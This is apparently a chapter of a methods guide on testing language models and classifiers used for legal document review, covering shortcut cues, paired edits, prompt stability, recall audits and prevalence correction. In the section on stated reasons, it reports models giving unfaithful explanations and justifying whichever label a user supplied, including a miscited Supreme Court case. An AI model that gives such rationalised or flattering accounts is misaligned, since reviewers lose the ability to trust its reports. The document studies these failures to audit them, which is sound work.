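Sometimes the cue a classifier uses is the label itself, written in the document. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained classifiers to tell sensitive US diplomatic cables from non-sensitive ones. The cables came from WikiLeaks, and the reference labels were the classifications officials had given them. Many cables repeat the classification in the text, as a code such as "(C)" or "(S)" at the start of a paragraph, a statement that the cable is secret, or a distribution notice. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 99.0% accuracy on the raw cables and 86.26% on a set without these markings.

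The raw and cleaned sets were different samples of cables, which may explain some of the drop. Scoring the same cables with and without the markings would have shown how much.

Removing the markings still left length as a possible cue. The median sensitive cable in the cleaned set had 276 words, and the median non-sensitive one had 64. The researchers report that a classifier using only length did substantially worse than their other six models, but they give no figure. The weakest of those six scored 83.91%, and labelling every cable sensitive would score about 52%, so a length-only classifier could have scored 75% and still fit their description. Comparing accuracy among cables of similar length would show how much the accuracy depends on length.

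All six were trained classifiers, but a language model working from written instructions can also use an answer that appears in the text. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) includes court datasets whose decisions contain the names of the labels. For most of the language models tested on those datasets, part of the agreement with the reference labels came from those names.

Search terms can have a similar effect on judgements of relevance. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) inserted the words of a query into random and irrelevant passages and found that this strongly influenced the models' labels. Among unaltered passages, those that GPT-4o wrongly labelled relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. GPT-4o's overall agreement with human judges was about as high as agreement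 between humans, so measuring agreement did not reveal this weakness. The models tested are now obsolete, but aiR made a similar mistake in the subpoena case when it treated industry terms as signs of responsiveness.

Before testing a model on old FOIA or litigation files, a team should remove anything earlier reviewers added, such as exemption codes, database labels or a folder name like "Privileged". Stamps and footers added by the original author are part of the record, so the model may see them in a real review. The team should separately measure how much they affect the model's labels.

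### A keyword-only baseline

A team can test how well cues alone reproduce the labels by writing a program that uses only those cues. The team first needs a list of candidate cues. *UNMASK* (2026) gets one by showing a language model batches of unlabelled examples and asking it for patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model also writes a true-or-false rule that software can run on any text. In a privilege review, the list might include opinion verbs, first-person words, lawyers' names, the word "privileged" and the length of the email.

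The team then trains a simple classifier on those cues alone, using half of the reference labels, and scores both it and the language model on the other half. The language model passes if it clearly beats the classifier. If the two score about the same, the test gives no evidence that the model does more than spot cues. On the invented file above, a model with 84% accuracy would fail, because spotting verbs alone already gives 83%.

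A high baseline does not prove that the model relies on the cues. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. They trained classifiers on summaries of the published judgments to predict whether a claimant won. These summaries can reveal the result because judges write the judgments after deciding the case. A language model reviewed the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best transparent classifier used and marked 200 that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for winning, losing and other outcomes.

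| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, suspect ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |
| Employment law specialists with the same summaries | about 51 |

A baseline using only the 200 phrases beat the specialists. Yet the full classifier lost only 1.4 points without them, because the remaining text carried much of the same information. A team should therefore run the baseline to measure what the phrases can achieve alone, and also remove them from the text to measure how much the labeller being tested relies on them.

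Both results depend on the list of cues, which was not very reliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor on 53% and with a doctoral candidate on 67%, while the professor and the candidate agreed with each other on 73%. One of the supposed giveaways was "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a common type of wage claim and does not obviously reveal who won.

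### Scoring the conflict cases

With reference labels and a list of cues, a team can fill in the four cells of the verb table for its own documents and report the model's error rate in each. The model passes if it does about as well on conflict cases as on the other passages, and fails if its mistakes are concentrated in the conflict cases. In the invented file, conflict cases make up 17% of the passages, so a labeller whose mistakes were unrelated to verbs would make about 17% of them on conflict cases, whereas the verb-spotter makes all of its mistakes there.

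In a comparison by Watson and colleagues, legal experts marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims as containing language that revealed the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on those claims than on the rest.

A model may score lower on conflict cases because they are harder to label, since a recommendation in unusual language may be hard for people too. To check for this, a second lawyer should label the same cases without seeing the model's answers. If the lawyer gets 90% right and the model gets 60%, difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

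The main obstacle is finding enough test passages. In the invented file, only 30 of the 590 passages without an opinion verb are privileged, so a lawyer would have to read about 20 passages to find each privileged one. If the model labelled 24 of those 30 correctly, its recall on them would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 90%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

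### Changing a fact or only the wording

A team can make its own conflict cases by editing real documents and pairing each original with its edited version. Some edits change a legally important fact but leave the passage the same, while others change the wording or format without changing the legal position.

| Change | First version | Second version | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision date | A memo of 3 March argues for option B; the agency decided on 10 March | The same memo; the agency had adopted option B on 20 February | Exempt, then not exempt |
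| Recipient | An official sends advice to the deputy secretary | The official sends it to a company lobbying for the proposal | Exempt, then not exempt |
| Lawyer's role | "Do you see a problem with this clause?" goes to the company's legal adviser | The same question goes to the same lawyer, who now runs the sales team | Privileged, then not privileged |
| Footer | An invitation to lunch | The same invitation, marked "privileged and confidential" | Not privileged in either |
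| Opinion words removed | "I think we should delay the launch" | "Proposal: delay the launch" | Deliberative in both |
| Opinion words added | "Enrolment is 2,200" | "I can confirm that our enrolment is 2,200" | Not deliberative in either |

If the instructions omit the decision date or the people's roles, the model will fail the first three tests however well it can apply the law. That failure would still be worth knowing about, because the real review would be missing the same facts.

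Scoring should give credit for a pair only if both labels are right. A labeller that ignores the date gives both versions of the memo the same label and gets one right, so its accuracy is 50% but its score on pairs is zero. A good result would be correct labels on nearly all the pairs in which a fact changes, and almost no changes of label in the others. If the model labels lunch invitations as privileged once the footer is added, it is following the marking.

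Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 such pairs for Chinese criminal law. Each pair starts from a case whose facts support a charge. A language model rewrote one decisive condition so that the charge no longer held, and criminal lawyers inspected samples of the results. The researchers trained small models on some of the pairs, and the trained Qwen3-8B scored about 99% on the held-out pairs.

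The trained models did not match that score on cases edited differently. The researchers took cases from two other collections and made four versions of each: the full facts, the facts without inessential details, the facts without decisive support, and the bare accusation. When a version did not support the charge, the trained models still labelled the charge as established 94% to 97% of the time. In one of the two collections, Qwen's rate of this error rose from 63% before training to 96.5% afterwards. It had apparently learned to recognise how the researchers wrote their pairs. A team that uses pairs to improve a prompt therefore needs new ones for the final test, preferably written by someone else. The version without inessential details is also useful because it shows whether a model treats any shortened text as unsupported.

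*LexFlip* (2026) tests whether software detects single-word changes with legal consequences, such as replacing the French "doit" (must) with "peut" (may). It acknowledges that it lacks a matching set of paraphrases that preserve the meaning, so its results cannot show whether the software responded to the legal change or would have responded to any change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) has a more complete set of edits. It includes edits that should reverse the label, as well as paraphrases, layout changes, and longer and shorter versions that should not.

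*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, in which case a changed label is correct but the test flags it as an error. This is likely in legal text, where replacing "may" with "might" matters in some memos but not others. A lawyer who has not seen the model's answers should label both texts in every pair, and the team should drop any pair where the lawyer's labels differ from the intended ones.

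### Headers, custodians and topics

The headers that improved ChatGPT-3.5's labels may have helped by showing that a message stayed inside the government or by including a name or subject line that often appears with exempt material.

To separate these possibilities, a team can run the same documents with the full header, with no header, and with each name replaced by another that has the same role. Removing the header should change labels mainly where the sender, recipient or date matters, and the new label should then be "cannot tell". Replacing one government lawyer's name with another's should not change any labels. If labels change when "Elena Kagan" is replaced with the name of an unknown colleague in the same job, the model is using the name. File paths, software fields and attachment names are worth testing in the same way.

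Testing on files from new custodians and topics is broader, because it changes many cues at once. The test is as necessary for language models as for trained classifiers, since a prompt revised on one official's emails, or filled with examples on one subject, may not work well on other files.

The team should freeze the prompt, then test it on files from a custodian and topic that were not used to write it. It should compare recall and the false alarm rate between the old and new files, but not precision, which depends on prevalence. If the differences in both rates are within the margin of error, the prompt passes. If recall drops, say from 85% to 60%, the team should check which cues the missed passages lack before adding more examples. Otherwise, the new examples may only teach the model a second official's writing habits.

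### Rewording the instruction and repeating the run

If a label depends on the law and the document, it should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions. To test this, a lawyer can write five versions of the instructions with the same legal content. The team runs each version on the same passages, and runs one of them five times unchanged. It then counts how many individual labels differ.

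Comparing accuracy is not enough, because individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a target statement. The researchers kept the contract and target statement fixed but changed which other statements were shown with it, how many answers the model had to give and in what order. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 75 correct answers out of 90 both times, but seven answers changed. Three became right, three became wrong, and one went from one wrong answer to another. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when it was told to give its answer for the target statement last instead of first.

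Some of those changes would have happened even if the request had stayed the same. Terra's seven changes involved five statements, and all five also got varying answers when the request was repeated unchanged. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison. For each of 30 statements, they sent twelve identical requests and twelve more spread over four layouts.

| Model | Same answer to 12 identical requests | Same answer across four layouts |
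|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

A team that only reran the same prompt would have thought Sonnet was almost perfectly stable. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used 30 statements, but chance doesn't easily explain a drop as large as Sonnet's.

Older models could be unstable even on identical requests. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions to each of three models 20 times, with the settings that should vary the output least. The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any; the answers differed only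 in the weight given to the arguments. An unstable label may therefore mean the passage is a close call, which makes it a good candidate for a lawyer to read.

Rewording also matters more for some tasks than for others, so a team cannot assume that a prompt is stable because a similar one was stable on another task. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that changing one phrase in the question raised a model's F1 on news topics from 60.6 to 80.5. On European Union legal documents, four wordings all scored between 9.3 and 11.9.

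Vague prompts make the test harder to interpret, because a model that isn't given a definition of "deliberative" may use a different one each time. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) examines this by comparing ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the permitted labels. In a legal review, every version of the prompt should contain the same definition and the same rule for disputed material such as talking points. Otherwise a label may change because the prompts gave the model different legal rules.

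The instructions pass if few labels change and lawyers consider most of the affected passages borderline. If 8% of labels change, a review of 100,000 documents would contain 8,000 labels that depend on phrasing, even if accuracy is the same every time.

Stable labels can still be wrong, since a model that labels every document privileged would pass any stability test. On 93 further contracts, Sonnet gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 statements, and six of those answers were wrong. A majority vote of three answers cannot fix such errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that voting changed accuracy on these contracts by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the model. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal language, compares some models to stopped clocks because they gave the same judgement in most scenarios.

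### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many review tools print a reason beside each label, but that reason does not establish that the model applied the law. A model can write a sound legal argument for a label it produced on other grounds. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in a legal setting can look principled while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern.

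Baron and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 justified whichever label they gave it. They reused the two paragraphs with options for compensating uranium miners. Both are deliberative, but ChatGPT had labelled them differently in reply to a neutral question. When they told it that both paragraphs were deliberative and asked for a justification, it wrote that the two options were part of a consultative process. When they told it that both were factual, it wrote that the text involved no "deliberative process or policy-making discussions".

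In arguing for the wrong answer, ChatGPT cited *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision, as a ruling on Exemption 5, although the case was about a different exemption. A reviewer who didn't know the case would have had little reason to doubt the citation.

ChatGPT accepted the wrong answer in most of the researchers' trials. In one exception, they told it a factual passage was deliberative, and it replied that the passage was factual. The prompts also asked it to justify the answer they supplied, so it agreed partly because it was following instructions. The trials show that ChatGPT could give plausible reasons for either label, but they do not measure how often a passing hint would change a label it would otherwise get right.

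A team can test whether an earlier reviewer's decision sways the model by running each passage with a neutral question, then with a note that the reviewer chose "exempt", then with a note that the reviewer chose "not exempt". The model passes if its labels stay the same. If they change to match the note, the team needs to hide earlier decisions from the model, and staff who want a second opinion should not ask it to "explain why this is exempt".

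The reasons a model gives can also suggest which wording influenced its label. In an email about ending Social Security benefits for Nazi suspects, a White House official warned that opponents would accuse the president of compromising prosecutions. ChatGPT added the mistaken paragraph about law enforcement records to its answer on this email when the researchers repeated their prompt, but not the first time. Its reason was that the two critics named in the email seemed to be involved in an investigation, but they were actually threatening to protest. Baron and colleagues suspected that the word "prosecution" had caused the mistake. This is a reasonable guess, but one answer cannot confirm it, since the answers varied between runs. Testing it would require replacing the word with a neutral phrase, running both versions many times and comparing how often the mistake appears.

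A model's stated reasons may also omit a cue that affected its answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pieces of writing and added labels about who had written each piece or how recent it was. The labels shifted the models' verdicts, but the written justifications never mentioned them. Similarly, a footer could influence a model's privilege label even if the model's explanation mentions only legal advice.

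*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) detects these problems by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. A review team can run a small version of this test by editing a document and having the model label it again. Suppose the model labels an email privileged "because counsel is giving legal advice". The team changes counsel to an accountant and reruns the model, then restores counsel, removes the email's footer, and reruns it. If the label stays the same after the first edit but changes after the second, the explanation was probably both unsound and incomplete.

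A document may be privileged for two independent reasons, so a label that stays the same when one is removed is not always suspect. The team should also run each version several times, because labels can vary randomly between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the model's answer. If a team tests labels without explanations but asks for them in the real review, it has tested a different set-up.

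Asking another model to grade the reasons is a weak substitute for these tests. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), researchers had language models judge whether passages that software had picked out adequately supported the outcomes of human rights cases. Several models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert on a sample of 30 documents, and they often disagreed with one another about the same document.

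## Sampling a finished review to estimate what was missed

A model that passes every test on edited passages can still miss documents in a particular review, because its recall also depends on the files. To estimate how many it missed, experts have to label a random sample of those files. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a procedure for this. Three of them work for Relativity, but most of their statistical advice is standard, and some is stricter than common e-discovery practice.

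### The audit, step by step

1. Before the review starts, write down the recall and precision it has to reach, the confidence level, who will label the sample, and what the team will do if the review falls short.
2. After the review, draw a random sample from the whole collection, including documents that the model or the reviewers rejected.
3. Have lawyers who know the subject label the sample without seeing the earlier labels.
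4. Calculate recall and precision, each with a confidence interval.
5. Compare the results with the written criteria. If the review falls short, find the cause, correct it and audit again with a fresh sample.

Ahmadia and colleagues work through an invented case with a million documents. People read 200,000 of them, a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions handled 300,000, and a language model labelled 500,000. Senior lawyers who had not worked on the review then labelled a random sample of 1,600.

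| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review: responsive | 350 | 98 | 448 |
| Review: not responsive | 50 | 1,102 | 1,152 |
| Total | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Recall is 350 of 400, or 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 91%. Precision is 350 of 448, or 78%, with an interval from 74% to 82%.

An overall figure like this can be high even when one part of the review is weak. If responsive documents are spread evenly, about 80 of the 400 come from the part that people read. Suppose those readers missed 35 of the 80, for a recall of 56%, while the two kinds of software missed 15 of the other 320. Overall recall would still be 87.5%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the single sample as the default because courts and opponents judge the production as a whole. The team can still count the 50 misses by method without any extra reading.

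Teams often ask for a sample of 385 documents because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that to estimate recall with that margin, all 385 must be responsive documents. If 25% of the collection is responsive, the team needs a total sample of about 1,540, and if 2% is responsive, about 19,000. These figures assume the worst case, a recall near 50%. With recall near 90%, about 140 responsive documents are enough, but at 2% prevalence that still means reading about 7,000 documents.

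Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make the same complaint about the 385 figure and are more sceptical of recall estimates in general. They accept that a sample can reveal a major failure but deny that it can guarantee success. Recall was devised to compare search methods under the same conditions, and it doesn't show whether further searching would find enough to justify the cost. Grossman and Cormack also estimate that if one expert read an entire collection and were scored against a second expert's independent labels, the first would reach only about 65% recall and 65% precision. A measured recall of 90% or more against a blind expert is therefore impressive, and a reason to check that the expert really was blind.

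### Setting the target and responding to a failure

Ahmadia and colleagues reject a universal recall target, such as 75% or 80%, because the right balance between missed documents and extra work differs between cases. The team should state whether its target applies to the estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval. If a sample contains 100 responsive documents and the review found 80 of them, the estimate meets an 80% target, but the true recall could easily be 72%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, the review would need to have found about 87 of 100 responsive documents in the sample, or 334 of 400. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) bases a stopping rule on this kind of lower bound. Reviewers continue until they can be confident that they have reached the target, and a larger sample lets them stop sooner.

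A team using a language model can run an audit before paying for the full review. Ahmadia and colleagues advise developing the prompt on a small, varied set of documents and then testing it on a random sample of about 1,000 from the whole collection. The person who writes the prompt should not see the test documents. A sample of 1,000 is enough only if the category is fairly common, since one that size from the opioid archive contained just 73 responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues still recommend a final audit in most cases, because new documents may arrive and lawyers may change some of the model's labels. If the prompt, the model or the type of document changes, the earlier test may no longer apply.

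After a failure, the team should read the missed documents before changing anything. If most come from one custodian or one type of file, people can read more of that material. If they have little in common, the prompt probably describes the category badly. Ahmadia and colleagues also suggest having different reviewers re-read the flagged documents when precision is too low. After any of these repairs, the team has to repeat the audit to check whether the repair worked.

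Repeated audits make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose true recall is 75%, an audit passes if it estimates recall of at least 80%, and each sample contains 100 responsive documents. One audit has about a 15% chance of passing, but with five audits the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. The team should keep and report every result.

Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that opposing parties avoid promising an exact recall, because they know little about the collection at the start. The parties might later accept a lower recall if further work would cost too much. This is sensible when both sides agree, but if a team privately lowers its own target after seeing the result, the audit can no longer show that the review missed too much.

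### An elusion test with numbers

Many teams sample only the documents that the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 12,000 of 100,000 documents as belonging to a category. Experts read all 12,000 and agree with 9,600 of the flags. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 88,000 unflagged documents and find 6 that belong to the category.

Elusion rate = 6 / 1,500 = 0.4%

Estimated misses = 0.004 × 88,000 = 352

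Recall = 9,600 / (9,600 + 352) = 96%

Six is a small count, and another sample could easily have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or between 129 and 766 missed documents. Recall is therefore between about 93% and 99%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the set-aside pile. If the experts had checked only 400 of the flagged documents and estimated the 9,600 from those, the recall interval would hardly have changed.

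A symmetrical margin, such as "96% plus or minus 3", is a poor way to report a high recall estimate, because recall cannot exceed 100% and has more room to fall than to rise. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) recommends a simulation. Software repeatedly draws plausible numbers of relevant documents for the flagged and set-aside piles, based on what the experts found in each sample, and calculates recall each time. The middle 95% of these recall values form the interval.

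Webber also shows that a small sample can badly overestimate recall. In one example, a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its recall is 25%. If experts read 100 documents from each pile, their recall estimate averages 31%. About one time in twenty, they find no relevant documents in the pile left behind and estimate recall at 100%. People auditing their own work therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small, unless they also have to report a confidence interval.

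### When the category is rare

Now suppose the model correctly flags only 400 documents, it sets aside 88,000 as before, and the experts find no misses in a sample of 1,500. The estimated recall is 100%. But by the statistical rule of three, when a sample of n documents contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Highest plausible elusion rate = 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%

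Highest plausible number of misses = 0.002 × 88,000 = 176

Lowest plausible recall = 400 / (400 + 176) = 69%

The same 176 misses would lower recall only to 98% if there were 9,600 correct flags. But with only 400 correct flags, almost a third of the category could be missing, even though the experts read 1,500 documents and found nothing wrong.

The estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. To show that recall is at least 90%, the team has to rule out more than 44 misses among the 88,000 documents, which takes a sample of about 5,900 with no misses. Even if true recall were 95%, with 21 documents missed, the experts would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one of them in a sample that size.

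Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example with 500,000 documents, an estimated 10,000 of them responsive. The review labels 8,500 responsive, and a sample of 1,500 from the rest contains 10 misses. They calculate a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%, and suggest reporting the wide interval openly.

Their calculation treats the 10,000 as exact, although it also comes from a sample. Checking the flagged documents too would be better. If 79% of the 8,500 flags were right, which fits their estimate, the review found about 6,700 responsive documents, and the same 10 misses would put recall between about 53% and 80%.

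### Reading more where misses are likely

A team can use the experts' time better by dividing the set-aside pile into groups, or strata, and reading a larger share of the groups where it expects misses. In a privilege review, one stratum might contain the set-aside documents that name a lawyer. The experts read a random sample from each stratum, and the team scales up the results separately:

Estimated misses in a stratum = documents in the stratum × misses found / documents read

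Suppose the model in the rare-category example missed 100 documents, so its recall is 80%, and 96 of them are among 4,000 set-aside documents that name a lawyer. A simple random sample of 1,500 set-aside documents has about an 18% chance of containing none of the 100. If the experts instead read 750 documents that name a lawyer and 750 that don't, they should find about 18 of the missed documents.

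| Stratum | Documents | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a lawyer | 4,000 | 750 | 18 | 96 |
| Does not name a lawyer | 84,000 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 88,000 | 1,500 | 18 | 96 |

The estimated recall is 400 / 496, or 81%. The experts can also examine the 18 misses in the sample to see what went wrong. An analyst who forgot to scale each stratum separately would apply the overall rate of 18 misses in 1,500 to all 88,000 documents, estimate 1,056 misses and report a recall of 27%.

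Stratifying leaves the team less certain about the large stratum. If a sample of 750 documents there contains no misses, the stratum could still contain up to 336, compared with 176 in the whole pile after a simple random sample of 1,500 with no misses. Each document read in the stratum represents 112 others, so finding one miss would lower the estimated recall from 81% to 66%. Stratifying helps a team find a problem it suspects, but to guarantee high recall for a rare category, the experts have to read thousands of ordinary-looking documents.

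The choice of strata matters too. If the model misses privileged emails because they lack a lawyer's name, those emails all fall in the large, thinly sampled stratum. Webber notes that stratifying improves accuracy only when prevalence differs between strata. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient for most reviews.

### What a partial check leaves out

An elusion test covers only the documents from which the team draws the sample. Grossman and Cormack complain that e-discovery teams often test the software alone and ignore responsive documents lost before or after it. They give an example in which search terms find 70% of the responsive documents, the software finds 80% of those that remain, and human reviewers accept 75% of what the software finds:

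0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

If the collection contains 1,000 responsive documents, this is what happens to them:

| Outcome | Responsive documents | In the software's set-aside pile? |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by search terms | 300 | No |
| Set aside by the software | 140 | Yes |
| Flagged by the software, then rejected by reviewers | 140 | No |
| Produced | 420 | No |

A sample of the software's set-aside pile can detect only the 140 misses in that pile. The team would estimate recall at 420 / (420 + 140), or 75%, when actual recall is 42%. A larger sample of the same pile would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Reviewers' wrong rejections also explain how the check in the opioid review could produce a figure of 100%.

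To measure all three losses, the team has to draw the sample from the collection before anyone applies search terms, and compare the experts' labels with what the team finally produced. Ahmadia and colleagues define the population as all the documents reviewed. That population includes documents the reviewers wrongly rejected, but it would leave out the 300 documents in this example that never reached the review.

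### Correcting a count

People sometimes use labels to calculate totals. An agency might want to know how much of its email is deliberative, or a researcher might compare how much different agencies withhold. Labeling errors can make these totals wrong even when the model is useful for finding documents.

The best Qwen prompt tested by Larooij and Graus had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.542, in a collection where 28.7% of the sentences were deliberative. The correct flags therefore made up 0.80 × 28.7%, or 22.9%, of all sentences. Since only 54.2% of the flags were correct, the model must have flagged 22.9 / 0.542, or about 42%, of all sentences. Anyone who estimated the share of deliberative sentences by counting flags would report 42% instead of 29%.

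The correction uses sensitivity, another name for recall, and specificity, the share of items outside the category that the model correctly leaves unflagged. False alarms made up 42.3% − 22.9%, or 19.4%, of all sentences. The other 71.3% of the collection was not deliberative, so the false alarm rate was 19.4 / 71.3, or 27.2%, and the specificity was 72.8%. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share that a model flags is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

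flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.423 + 0.728 − 1) / (0.800 + 0.728 − 1) = 0.29

This works only if the error rates apply to the files the analyst is counting. Suppose 8% of the sentences in a new official's files are deliberative and the model's sensitivity is still 80%, but its specificity has risen to 80% because the ordinary emails are easier to recognise. The model flags 24.8% of the sentences. Using the old specificity, the formula gives a prevalence of −4.5%, which is impossible. If specificity had fallen instead, the estimate would be too high but still plausible, and the analyst would be unlikely to notice the error.

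*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this danger using models that marked other models' answers to exam questions. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well the labeller separates the two classes. A small denominator magnifies any error in the rates. On biology questions, the denominator for one marking model was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using borrowed error rates produced a confident but wrong estimate that the more accurate model was worse. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the rates separately for each group before sharing them across groups. In a FOIA office, each custodian or type of file would be a group.

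The correction also fails if a labeller flags nothing, because no formula can recover the true number from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported none in one set of conversations.

Rare categories need many expert labels on documents outside the category, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains. Suppose 1% of documents are privileged and a model has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It flags 2.9% of the collection, almost three times the true share. If experts check 500 documents that aren't privileged and find 10 false alarms, the false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 3.7%. The estimated share of privileged documents, corrected for the model's errors, could then be from below zero to 2.2%. With 5,000 such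 documents and 100 false alarms, the range for the corrected share shrinks to about 0.5% to 1.4%.

### False conclusions from model-made labels

A model's labels can give the correct overall total and still show a false difference between groups. Suppose 29% of the sentences in each of two agencies' files are deliberative, but a model labels 34% of one agency's sentences deliberative and 24% of the other's, perhaps because their staff write differently. If both files have the same number of sentences, the overall figure is correct, but the agencies appear to differ by ten percentage points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general algebra for errors that cancel overall but still bias a comparison.

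In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs paid. The model rarely labelled a non-remote job as remote, so an audit of its "remote" labels would have found them very precise. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work near the top and miss long ones, which were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap was about 9% with the uncorrected labels and about 15% after correction.

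More data would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kinds of job. Farahat calculated a 95% confidence interval from the uncorrected labels in each of 200 resampled datasets, and none of the intervals contained the corrected figure. About two thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed. A study of whether deliberative records take longer to release could go wrong in the same way if the model mostly missed long emails.

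Farahat's remedy is a stratified audit of flagged and unflagged items by readers who cannot see the outcome under study. When one person read the job advertisements with the salaries visible, the labels followed pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading, though the difference was not conclusive. A language model read the audit sample first, and Farahat made or reconciled the final decisions, so the reference labels are not completely independent of language models.

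Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on a larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. Even the best group of models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. A researcher who picked among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

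These models are now old, and the 31% includes results that were barely statistically significant. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the rate approached 70%. The finding about prompt choice is harder to dismiss, because an agency or litigant could also try several prompts and publish the most convenient total. To prevent this, they should commit to one prompt before counting anything.

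*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites work showing that even classifiers with error rates below 1% can substantially bias an estimate.

### Combining a few expert labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates from other files. Experts label a random sample of the collection, and the analyst uses the model's labels on the whole collection to adjust for an unusual sample. Fiedler gives a version called PPI++, which for a simple share is:

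estimate = experts' share in sample + λ × (model's share in collection − model's share in sample)

Suppose experts label 300 of 1,000 sampled sentences (30.0%) deliberative. The model flags 43.0% of the sample but 42.3% of the whole collection, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many sentences of the kind it flags. With λ set to 1, the estimate for the collection is 30.0% − 0.7%, or 29.3%. The model flags far too many sentences, but this raises both of its percentages and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

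The weight λ should depend on how closely the model's labels follow the experts'. With Qwen's error rates and 1,000 expert labels, the margins would be roughly:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.8 points |
| With model labels, λ = 1 | ±3.0 points |
| With model labels, λ = 0.44 | ±2.5 points |

Giving the model's labels full weight makes the estimate slightly worse than ignoring them. With the best weight, they improve the estimate as much as about 300 extra expert labels would, however many sentences the model has labelled. For a yes-or-no label in a large collection, the gain depends on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Combining the model's labels with the 1,000 expert labels gives an estimate as accurate as one from 1,000 / (1 − MCC²) expert labels alone, which is about 1,300 at Qwen's MCC of 0.484 and about 5,300 at an MCC of 0.9. An agency that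 only wants a total can use this formula to decide whether running a model over millions of sentences is worthwhile.

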